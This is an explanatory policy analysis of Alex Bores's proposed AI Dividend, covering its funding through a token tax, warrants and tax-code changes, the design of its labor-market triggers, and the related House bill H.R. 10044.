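# Alex Bores's AI Dividend: a plan to pay Americans from taxes on AI

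## What Bores proposed

The AI Dividend is a proposed US program that would pay Americans directly if artificial intelligence (AI) displaced workers on a large scale. Payments would begin once published economic measures crossed set thresholds. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was then running for Congress, announced the plan on April 20, 2026. The money would come from a tax on AI use, rights to buy shares in the leading AI companies, and changes to how the tax code treats hiring and AI investment. Some of it would also go to training workers and overseeing AI. Bores lost his primary in June 2026 and never drafted the plan as a bill.

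Bores's campaign set out the plan in a policy memo, which it shared first with Axios. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quoted the memo's definition of the dividend as a payment program that "kicks in if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers." In *AI Is Moving Fast*, an article for the New York good-government group Citizens Union, Bores gave more detail on how the plan would work, including what form the government's stakes in AI companies would take.

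### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores was born in 1990 and has a bachelor's degree in industrial relations and economics and a master's in computer science. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. He has said he left over the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. Voters on Manhattan's Upper East Side elected him to the Assembly in 2022.

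Bores is best known for the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). He sponsored it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version that, among other changes, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

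In an interview on May 7, 2026, printed in full in the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), Bores called the law the strongest AI safety law in the country and said he was "embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country." The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* called it "comparatively weak" next to a Michigan Senate candidate's platform for public ownership and governance of AI. Both descriptions can be true, since few states have such a law.

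The AI Dividend would require far more of the same companies than the RAISE Act does. Under the RAISE Act, they must make disclosures to New York, pay a levy to fund the office that enforces the rules, and pay fines if they break them. Under the AI Dividend, the federal government would tax AI use and take a claim on the companies' future share value.

Bores was running in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, for the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up after 34 years in Congress. The June 23 primary drew more than $15 million in AI-backed spending for and against him, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), and he finished second to Micah Lasher. In September he co-founded a nonprofit called Who Decides. He wants it to unite the AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust around a shared minimum agenda,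 according to Gioino's *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (2026).

### From one line to a memo

Bores discussed cash payments before he had a plan for them. In *AI is coming for jobs*, Zeballos-Roig (2025) reported in December that Bores saw a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or income, as one part of the answer to AI. Bores said the case for it depended on AI companies producing "truly untold riches."

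The following February he published an AI platform for Congress, with 43 points by his own count, under eight headings from children's safety and deepfakes to data centers and frontier models. The dividend took up one line, which a blogger's summary, *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), lists last under the fifth heading, on workers. The proposals before it would make large companies report AI-related changes to their workforces, support retraining, stop employers from leaving hiring and firing to AI alone, and hold AI to human licensing rules for a transitional period.

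In that summary, the line reads as a tax on large companies in general. Axios reported it in February as a tax on large AI companies, a much smaller group, since most big firms buy AI rather than sell it. By April, Bores was instead proposing a tax on AI use, along with two other sources of money. He had also added the starting condition and the spending on training and oversight.

The February proposal on workforce reporting deserves more attention than it got, because the April plan would rely on it for the displacement data needed to determine payments. The news article *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* noted in April that federal data on displacement was limited, and that economists and senators had spent months urging the Department of Labor to expand its research.

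### When the program would start

Bores named three triggers, a trigger being a published economic measure that starts or stops payments when it crosses a set threshold:

- a sustained fall in the labor force participation rate, which is the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work;
- "wage compression" in the sectors that AI affects;
- a rapid rise in productivity due to AI without matching growth in jobs.

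The second, "wage compression," is ambiguous. Economists generally use the term for a narrowing of the gap between high and low pay, which can happen because low pay is rising. Bores evidently means downward pressure on pay, and a statute would have to define the term that way.

Bores wrote that triggers would start the program based on "real-world conditions, not political discretion." But in April, *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* reported that payments would begin when the government decides that AI has begun to displace workers meaningfully. That would be discretion, and it is a fair prediction of what would happen unless Congress writes exact numbers into the law. Two of the three triggers already require someone to judge which sectors AI has affected and which productivity gains are due to it.

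### Where the money would come from

The first source is a token tax. A token is a small unit of text or other data that AI companies use to measure, and usually price, the use of their models. In the memo, Bores called for a "modest tax on AI consumption". In his article, he narrowed this to commercial consumption, which might exempt a student using a chatbot at home. The tax is attractive because revenue would rise with AI adoption, without anyone having to forecast its pace.

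The second is a public stake in frontier AI companies, in the form of warrants. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now, called the strike price. Bores proposes warrants that are out of the money, meaning the strike price is above the current share price. If a share trades at $100 and the strike price is $300, the warrant pays nothing until the share price passes $300. He expects the warrants to pay out only if the companies succeed spectacularly at replacing human labor, which is when the public would most need the money.

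Third, Bores would change how the tax code treats labor and capital. He objects that a company can write off what it spends on AI but pays extra tax for hiring a person. The write-off is through depreciation, which lets a firm deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over the years it uses the equipment. The extra tax is mainly the payroll tax on wages, which employers and workers split to fund Social Security and Medicare. Bores would cut back depreciation for AI investment "when it leads to less work" and make hiring people cheaper than replacing them. He calls the present code "exactly backwards," which is a slight overstatement because firms also deduct wages from taxable profit.

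This third item is an odd source of funding. Smaller deductions for AI would raise revenue, but a lower tax on hiring would reduce it, and Social Security and Medicare already depend on the payroll tax. Bores did not give the rates that would determine whether the two changes together leave any money for payments.

### What the money would buy

The memo puts direct payments first. It also commits money to worker training and education, and to the government's capacity to "govern AI safely and fund independent oversight," a phrase Axios quoted. Bores did not specify how the money would be divided among the three.

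Bores is skeptical of job training as a remedy for lost work. Asked in the New York Editorial Board interview about drivers who might lose their jobs to autonomous cars, he said that training had not solved the losses from global trade and deindustrialization, and that anyone who claimed to have the answer was lying. He raised the idea of requiring a taxi medallion (the city's license to operate a cab) for driverless cars for a generation, to protect people who had put their savings into one. His doubts about training may help explain why he built the plan around cash.

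In his article, Bores says revenue would flow to all three uses once the thresholds are met. Read literally, this would delay funding for retraining until displacement had already appeared in national statistics. It would also delay funding for oversight, although the risks that oversight is meant to catch have no particular connection to the job market. A drafter would probably want to fund those two earlier. Bores also did not say whether the government would collect the token tax before the thresholds were met and, if so, where it would hold the money.

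### The reasons he gave

Bores mainly defends the dividend by comparing it to fire insurance, which people buy because they could not bear the loss, whether or not they expect a fire. The argument depends only on a real chance of mass job displacement, so someone who thinks the labor market will probably adjust can still accept it.

The plan only loosely resembles insurance, though. A homeowner pays premiums for years before any fire, while the AI Dividend's funding would mostly arrive as workers were displaced, since token revenue and warrant values would climb as AI spread. AI companies and their customers would also pay for the coverage, rather than the people covered. That makes the plan a better deal for workers than insurance, but a riskier one for the Treasury if displacement outpaced revenue.

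In the memo, Bores conceded that for decades new technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed. He argued that AI differs because the people building it say they are trying to automate all human labor. Bores granted that they may not succeed. Their stated aim is weak evidence that they will, and companies that are raising capital have reasons to talk up their products. *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* cited an Irish government report of falling employment among young workers in industries with high exposure to AI, and a Stanford study that linked companies' AI initiatives to a poor job market for young graduates. Those findings suggest trouble for people at the start of their careers, which is much narrower than the economy-wide shift that the triggers describe.

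Bores also challenged AI companies to support his plan. He told Axios that doing so would show they meant what they said about sharing the wealth, and that if they did not, their talk was "window dressing."

Bores wrote that once a few companies have grown enormously rich and displaced workers across the economy, demanding a share of them will be far harder than setting up the structure now. This argument for acting early is very strong for the warrants, because the government gains from a rise in the share price only if it fixes the strike price beforehand. The argument is less clear for the payments. Mass job losses would strengthen the companies, but they would also anger millions of voters, and Congress might well find it easier to pass cash relief in a crisis than before one.

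Bores also argued that the gains from AI should flow back to the public because AI companies' wealth is "built off our data, our ideas, our work." If that is right, the public has a claim whether or not anyone loses a job, and the natural program is a dividend paid permanently to everyone. Insurance would instead start paying after a loss, and perhaps pay only the people who suffered it. Bores called his program a dividend, but a loss would trigger its payments, as with insurance.

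### What a bill would have to settle

That tension is clearest in who would be paid. Bores wrote of payments to "Americans" and of a floor for them to stand on. In the memo, he described people using the money to learn new skills, care for family, start something new or just keep up, which suggests a payment to nearly everyone. But the April news article reported that the money would go to Americans whose jobs AI had replaced. At an illustrative $1,000 a month, every million recipients would cost $12 billion a year, so paying all adults would cost many times more than paying only displaced workers.

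The other gaps are of the same kind. Bores fixed the parts of the program and almost none of the numbers. Someone drafting it would have to decide, roughly in this order:

- how far each trigger measure must move and for how long, whether one trigger is enough, who certifies it, and what stops the payments again;
- the rate of the token tax, whether it falls on the number of tokens or on their price, and who owes it;
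- which companies must issue warrants, for what share of their stock, at what strike price and for how many years, and what they get in return;
- how much depreciation to withdraw, how to establish that a given AI investment led to less work, and how far to cut the tax on hiring;
- who receives a payment, how large it is, how often it comes, and what portion of the money goes to training and oversight instead;
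- which of these parts Congress could pass, and whether they would have to pass together.

None of these can be settled alone. A sensitive trigger, for example, would start payments early, when token revenue was still small and the warrants were probably out of the money. The drafter would then have to accept smaller checks, a higher tax rate or borrowing. A trigger that delayed payments until the money came in would leave the first people displaced with nothing from the program until then.

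## Deciding when payments start

Bores joined his three triggers with "or," so crossing any one threshold would start payments. By late 2026, each trigger could have started them if its threshold were loose, but none would have if the thresholds were strict. Unemployment was only 4.0% at the time, and the clearest signs of displacement were among workers in their early twenties. A drafter would have to set the thresholds and choose an official data series for each trigger.

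### Labor force participation

The participation rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS usually publishes the rate on the first Friday of the following month, so the figure is only weeks old. It was 61.8% in November 2026, down from 62.5% a year earlier, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles the official data. In July it was 61.4%, which Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026) noted was the lowest since 1976 outside the pandemic. A trigger set at a fall of half a percentage point over a year would have started payments that summer.

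Most of the fall had little to do with jobs disappearing. In the St. Louis Fed's *What’s Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), the economist Alexander Bick split the decline between December 2025 and June 2026 into three parts:

- 43% came from a statistical correction in January, when BLS adopted new population estimates with more older people in them;
- 16% came from the population continuing to age;
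- 41% came from lower participation among people of a given age.

Nearly all of the last part came in June, when participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell about 0.6 percentage points. Outside the early pandemic, participation in that group had not fallen that much in one month since 1968. Bick called the drop concerning but found that it mostly reversed a rise over the preceding months.

The January correction is the most awkward part for a drafter. Only about 19% of people over 65 are in the labor force, compared with about 84% of those aged 25 to 54, so giving older people more weight lowers the overall rate even if nobody's behavior changes. Employ America's *the labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* explains that the government makes such updates every January without revising earlier data. The 2026 update alone lowered the rate by 0.35 points,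 so a change in method would have accounted for 70% of the drop needed to start national payments under a half-point trigger.

The same weakness appears over longer periods. Participation averaged 67.1% in 2000, 66.0% in 2004 and 62.7% in 2015. The 2001 and 2008 recessions contributed, as did young people staying in school longer, but much of the decline came from aging. The San Francisco Fed's *How Labor Force Participation Has Diverged Across Genders* (2026) estimated separate trends for 44 groups by age, gender and education, and found that changes in the groups' sizes explained much of the long-run movement in the overall rate.

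The table applies illustrative thresholds to two periods before generative AI and to late 2026. It uses annual averages for the earlier periods and the latest 12-month comparison for 2026. It also includes the productivity rules, discussed later in this section, for comparison.

| Illustrative rule | Early 2000s | After the 2008 crisis | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation at least 0.5 points below a year earlier | No | Yes, 2009 to 2011 | Yes |
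| Participation at least 1 point below five years earlier | Yes, 2004 and 2005 | Yes, 2010 to 2016 | No |
| Productivity up more than 3% in a year while jobs fall | Yes, 2002 and 2003 | Yes, 2009 and 2010 | No |
| Productivity up more than 2% in a year, jobs up less than 1% | Yes, 2001 to 2003 | Yes, 2009 and 2010 | Yes |

The five-year rule would have triggered payments for seven years in a row after the 2008 crisis. It would not trigger them today, largely because the pandemic was still holding down participation five years ago.

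The best repair is to hold the age mix fixed by averaging the age groups' participation rates using the population shares of a chosen base year. In Bick's figures, the published rate fell 1.5 percentage points between June 2019 and June 2026, while changes in the age mix alone would have lowered it by 1.7. With the age mix fixed, participation rose slightly.

A simpler correction is to count only people aged 25 to 54. Wolfers (2026), in *No, Unemployment Isn’t Falling Because Workers Are Giving Up*, used that group to show that the share of people with a job had been basically flat for three or four years. But unlike a fixed age mix, this range leaves out nearly everyone in their early twenties, where the evidence of harm from AI is strongest.

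The statute would also need a rule for missing data. The government did not conduct the household survey for October 2025, because funding had lapsed. A trigger that required six consecutive year-on-year declines would have had no year-earlier figure to compare with the one for October 2026.

### Pay in affected sectors

No official series measures pay in the sectors that AI affects. A drafter would have to build one from data that BLS collects for other reasons.

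Average hourly earnings are the fastest option. BLS publishes them monthly by industry, along with the jobs figures, and revises them in the next two reports. But they only cover people who still have jobs, so the average can rise if companies stop hiring junior staff. In April 2020, average pay jumped because so many low-paid people had lost their jobs.

The Employment Cost Index avoids this by tracking pay for a fixed mix of jobs. It comes out about a month after each quarter ends and covers broad occupational groups as well as industries. Occupation matters because researchers usually score exposure to AI by occupation, and a programmer may work for a bank, a hospital or a city government. State unemployment insurance records cover nearly every job, but national figures from them take about half a year to appear.

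Current figures conflict on whether real pay is rising. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly wages rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose about 3.7%, a real pay cut of about 0.7%. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that real hourly compensation rose 0.7% over the year to the third quarter. The second measure includes benefits, and the periods differ slightly. A statute that referred only to "real pay" would let someone choose the measure that gave the answer they wanted.

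Inflation alone can also set off a trigger based on real pay. Real hourly earnings fell year on year from spring 2021 to spring 2023, mostly before companies had begun using generative AI. The drafter could avoid this by comparing pay in occupations exposed to AI with pay in other occupations, since inflation affects both. The trigger might require pay to grow at least two percentage points more slowly in the exposed occupations for four consecutive quarters.

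A drafter might instead read "wage compression" as workers getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. BLS put that share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it also fell through much of the 2000s, so a record low is poor evidence of AI's effect.

Even a well-designed trigger based on pay might miss the displacement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that companies adjusted to AI mainly by employing fewer young people, with much less change in pay. This makes pay a poor choice for a trigger that could start payments on its own, though it would work better as supporting evidence.

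### Productivity growth without job growth

BLS publishes output per hour worked about five weeks after each quarter ends and revises the figure about a month later. The revisions can be large. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, published in November, as annualized growth of 3.6%. On December 8, BLS raised it to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020, with hours worked unchanged. A 4% threshold for starting payments would have been met only after the revision.

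Growth over a full year is steadier. It was 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and 2.4% in the revision, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The choice of sector also matters. Over the same year, productivity rose 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations and fell slightly in manufacturing.

The job figures used in this trigger are also revised after they are published. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and BLS lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). September's gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000. Over the 12 months to November, the economy added about 760,000 jobs, an increase of roughly 0.5%.

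Whether job growth is weak depends on how many people want jobs. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker put average growth over the last three months at 47,000 jobs a month. With net immigration near zero, Baker said, most estimates suggest this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. A law that defined "no job growth" as fewer than, say, 100,000 new jobs a month would count a shrinking labor force as displacement. The share of people with jobs would be a better measure.

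The early 2000s are a serious problem for this trigger. Productivity grew by about 4% in 2002 and nearly as much in 2003, while payrolls kept shrinking until August 2003, almost two years after the recession ended. Productivity grew faster then than it has in the past year, and job growth was weaker. So any pair of thresholds loose enough to start payments on today's figures would also have started them in 2002 and 2003.

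Bores's wording would exclude the early 2000s because it requires productivity growth to be "AI-driven." But the official data do not divide productivity growth by cause, so someone would have to estimate AI's share. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviewed studies in which AI cut the time for particular tasks by 15% to more than 50%. Such savings may not show up in national figures. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that they do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages, partly because adoption is uneven and other investments matter so much.

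### The missing unemployment rate

None of Bores's triggers uses the unemployment rate. The omission matters because people looking for work still count as part of the labor force, so a laid-off accountant who applies for jobs every week does not lower the participation rate. By contrast, H.R. 10044, a House bill to tax AI, would tie its tax rate to unemployment.

Suppose AI displaces three million people, of whom two million keep looking for work and one million give up. With a labor force of about 172 million, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.2%. Labor force participation would fall by less than 0.4 points, not enough to cross even a half-point threshold. The share of adults with a job would fall by about 1.1 points, because it reflects all three million lost jobs.

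Adding the unemployment rate alone would create the opposite problem, because it falls when people stop looking for work. It fell from 4.5% to 4.0% over the year to November 2026 while, as Rainey reported, the labor force shrank by a million. Economists disagreed about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong" and said the economy was at or near full employment, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak."

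If displaced workers were giving up on finding work, the number of people outside the labor force who say they want a job should rise. Instead it fell from 6.2 million in May to 5.9 million in July, even as participation dropped. Gioino (2026), in *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%, the lowest in 50 years*, likewise reported that people were blaming AI for a decline that had more to do with the supply of workers. The cause was still unsettled in September, when Bloomberg's *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (2026) quoted an economist at Bank of America who thought weak demand for workers could be part of it, though probably not the biggest part.

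### Whether AI is the cause

The memo claims that forecasters expect 50% of jobs could be automated, but two forecasts near that number are not good guides to where a trigger should sit. The best-known recent one covers only entry-level white-collar jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of them within five years. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their figure was about what machines might become able to do, and employment grew over the following decade.

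The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to follow employment through September 2025. They compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI, and controlled for shocks that hit a whole company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the highly exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the people doing it, and they remained when the economists excluded technology companies.

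The economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data through June. The gap on a simpler descriptive measure had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article by 冷眸 (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and the economists found no widespread displacement across the economy. They also listed reasons for caution: the gap shrinks after controlling for education, partly began before generative AI was in wide use, and is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys.

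Public data show a weaker version of the same result. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. The result was negative in the national household survey, but the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed. A trigger based on this comparison could therefore start payments when young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen behind without shrinking, although Bores promised payments for displacement, which most people would take to mean lost work.

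In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment instead. They examined June through August 2026, reasoning that new graduates struggle most in summer and that 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use to detect an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

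These findings do not necessarily conflict. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a sales assistant would count as a loss in an exposed occupation, but would not be unemployed. That person probably earns less as a result, but the AI Dividend's triggers would not detect this unless they measured pay in very fine detail.

Broader measures show little disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, and in October 2025 it found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT almost three years earlier. In a New York Fed survey that year, about 1% of service firms in the region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6% said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI, according to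 SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The survey doesn't count jobs that employers never advertised because of AI, since people rarely know when that happens.

Job losses confined to young workers would barely affect a national trigger. Suppose four million people in their early twenties would normally hold exposed jobs, and 19% of those jobs disappeared. Even if none of the people affected found other work, only 760,000 more people would be without jobs, less than 0.3% of adults. To respond to such losses, the program would need a separate trigger for young workers.

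### Making employers report AI layoffs

One way to get better evidence is to require companies to report it. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, which the payroll studies suggest account for most of its effect on jobs.

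Since 2025, New York has used a simpler method, asking employers who file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if automation contributed. Almost none did in the first year. A company that reorganizes after buying AI tools can truthfully give several reasons for a layoff, and admitting to automation brings bad publicity. Some executives instead have an incentive to blame AI, because investors may prefer that explanation to falling sales.

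Both problems would get worse if the reports could start payments, because AI companies and their large customers would supply evidence for a program that their own taxes would help fund. The reports should not trigger payments on their own. Requiring them would still help researchers, especially if the Department of Labor could audit them against payroll records.

### What existing automatic programs show

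The US already has a program, extended benefits, that starts when unemployment crosses a threshold. It gives unemployed people additional weeks of payments after their regular state benefits run out. Under the basic rule, the program starts in a state when the share of covered workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may also adopt a rule based on total unemployment, with a threshold of 6.5%.

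The comparison with earlier years caused a problem after the 2008 crisis. By late 2010, unemployment had been high for so long that it was no longer rising, so states were about to lose extended benefits while millions of people were still out of work. Congress had to let states compare current unemployment with a third earlier year. The AI Dividend would be even more vulnerable to this problem, because displaced workers might never get their old jobs back.

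The Sahm rule is an even closer precedent. The economist Claudia Sahm devised it in 2019 to start automatic payments to households in a recession. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The rule had identified past recessions reliably, usually within a few months of their start. It signaled another in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because many people, including new immigrants, had started looking for work. In November 2026 the three-month average was 4.1%, the lowest in a year, so the rule was far from signaling a recession.

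Both examples partly support Bores's case for automatic triggers, since Congress is often slow to act in a downturn. But politics still affected both. Congress repeatedly changed the terms of extended benefits after 2008, and it could do the same to the AI Dividend. A trigger would also put pressure on the people who produce the data. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. A future president would have more reason to interfere if small changes in the data could determine whether a national program made payments.

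A realistic aim would be to make the judgment calls before the figures come in. Congress could set the measures and thresholds in the statute. A panel of statisticians could decide which occupations count as exposed to AI and how to handle missing data or changes in method. Nobody would then have to certify afterward that displacement was "meaningful".

### A sample rule for starting and stopping

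A drafter might combine two conditions, both of which must hold for six monthly reports in a row. The numbers are illustrative:

- the share of adults with a job, holding the age mix fixed, is at least 1 point below its average in a base year named in the statute;
- employment in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations has grown at least 5 percentage points less than in all other occupations since that year.

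The first condition counts displaced workers whether or not they keep looking for work. In the example of three million displaced people, it would cross its threshold, but the participation rate would not. Judging by the flat employment rate that Wolfers reported for people aged 25 to 54, the first condition would almost certainly not have crossed its threshold in late 2026, so payments would not have started.

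The second condition reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* also examined earlier episodes, in which employment in exposed jobs fell for both younger and older workers. A deep recession could therefore satisfy both conditions with no AI involved. Starting payments then would be a tolerable mistake, because people need money in a recession too. It would be much worse to start them because the population had aged, since they might never stop.

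Requiring six reports would delay payments. If employment dropped below the threshold in January, the sixth report would be June's, published in early July. Regular unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, so they would cover much of the wait for someone who had been laid off, but they would not help a graduate who had never been hired. A three-month rule would get money to that graduate sooner, but it would also be more likely to start payments because of a temporary dip, like the fall in participation in June and July 2026 that had largely reversed by September.

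Bores did not say what would end the payments. A rule based on year-on-year change would end them too early. If employment fell 2 points and stayed there, the change over the following year would be zero, and payments would stop even though employment had not recovered. The sample rule therefore compares employment with a fixed base year. Payments could end once employment had stayed within half a point of the base-year level for 12 months. Setting the stopping threshold closer to that level than the starting threshold would prevent small changes in the data from switching payments on and off.

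The payments could also affect the measure that controls them. If some recipients used the money to study or care for family, as Bores hoped, fewer adults would have jobs and the program would still seem necessary. A drafter could limit this by requiring Congress to vote on renewal after, say, five years. That would bring back political discretion, but Congress would have years of evidence on what the payments had done.

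## Taxing AI use by the token

Bores gave no rate for his token tax. The closest thing to a draft of it is H.R. 10044, a bill House Democrats introduced in August 2026 that would tax AI companies at 2% or 3% while unemployment is low. A 3% tax on OpenAI's sales at their late 2026 level would have raised about $1.5 billion a year, or less than $6 per American adult. A higher rate or a wider base could raise more, but the form of the tax matters at least as much as the rate.

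### A fixed charge or a share of the price

AI companies usually charge business customers per million tokens, so the most obvious token tax is a fixed amount on the same unit. The federal gasoline tax works this way, at 18.4 cents a gallon whatever gasoline costs. But AI prices are falling much faster than gasoline prices ever have, so a fixed tax would make up a growing share of what customers pay.

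If Congress charged $0.10 per million tokens when a million tokens cost $10, the tax would be 1%. If the price then fell thirteenfold, to about $0.77, the same ten cents would be a 13% tax. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold each year.

However, a benchmark cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model needs to reach the score, so it can fall even when token prices don't, because a newer model needs fewer tokens. A company that always buys the newest model may pay about the same per token year after year. Other estimates show much steeper declines than Epoch's. One argument against a token tax, as listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, was that token prices had fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. After one such year, the ten-cent charge would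 be twice the price of the tokens. Congress could not choose a fixed charge that would make sense across that range of price changes.

A fixed charge per token would also fall hardest on cheap models doing routine work. A charge of ten cents per million tokens would add a third to the price of a small model that costs $0.30 per million, but only 0.4% to the price of a top model that costs $25.

Tokens also have no standard size. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that argues for more research on token taxes, notes that the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Each developer designs its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a developer redesigned its tokenizer so that each token covered twice as much text, a fixed charge per token would raise half as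 much from the same use.

A tax on the price avoids most of this. If tokens double in size and sell for twice as much, the tax on a given amount of text stays the same. Irwin and colleagues therefore proposed a tax set as a percentage of the bill and collected at the point of sale. They would also set separate rates for different families of models to account for differences between tokenizers and languages, but a percentage tax makes that mostly unnecessary.

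The drawback is that revenue would depend on spending on AI, which can fall even as use grows. If use grew tenfold in a year while prices fell to one-thirteenth of their previous level, revenue would drop by 23%, perhaps while more people were losing their jobs. So far, spending has risen despite the price cuts. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But a program that relies on token revenue to grow with job losses depends on spending continuing to rise.

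Congress could let the rate move to meet a revenue target. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wrote H.R. 10044 and chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, suggested something similar in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). He cited the Universal Service Fund, which collects a fee from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor households and resets the fee every quarter. But a rate set this way can rise sharply if the revenue being taxed shrinks. The fund's fee rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025 as the phone revenue it draws on fell.

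### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The House sent it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, which handles taxes, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

Each year, a company covered by the tax would calculate two amounts and pay the larger. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, describes them as follows:

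- the token amount, which starts at 2% of the fair market value of the tokens the company processed;
- the transaction amount, which starts at 3% of what customers paid it for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

The transaction amount is always larger for a company that sells all its tokens at market prices. If a company processes $1 billion worth of tokens and sells them for $1 billion, the transaction amount is $30 million and the token amount is $20 million, so it owes $30 million. A company owes the token amount when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times what it was paid. If the same company gave most of its service away and took in only $400 million, the transaction amount would be $12 million, so it would owe the $20 million token amount.

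Casar told The New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the bill taxes the higher amount so that companies cannot avoid the tax by changing what counts as a token. But redefining tokens would not change their total market value, so this risk is small under either calculation. The token amount would be more useful for taxing free chatbots, steeply discounted services and software that includes AI at no stated price.

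The starting rates apply while an unemployment measure called U-4 is at or below 5.0%. Above that, formulas in the bill raise both rates. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. It is usually a few tenths of a point higher than the official unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November 2026, so the starting rates would apply today.

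U-4 is a better choice than the headline rate because it counts some of the people who have given up looking for work. But it doesn't separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession. Headline unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and under these rules a tax on AI would have risen too. This flaw matters less for a tax than for Bores's payments, since a wrongly timed tax increase on one industry is easier to undo than a national payment program.

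The tax would cover companies that develop a foundation model or sell access to one (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, 2026). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies can build products. According to PRIA's summary, the bill also covers companies that modify such a model and excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The tax would start one year after enactment. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

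The revenue would mainly fund public jobs, though up to 20% each year could go to job training, according to PRIA. Casar opposes giving cash to everyone and called a small universal basic income "dystopic" in the Times interview, so he and Bores could agree on the tax but disagree about how to spend most of the money.

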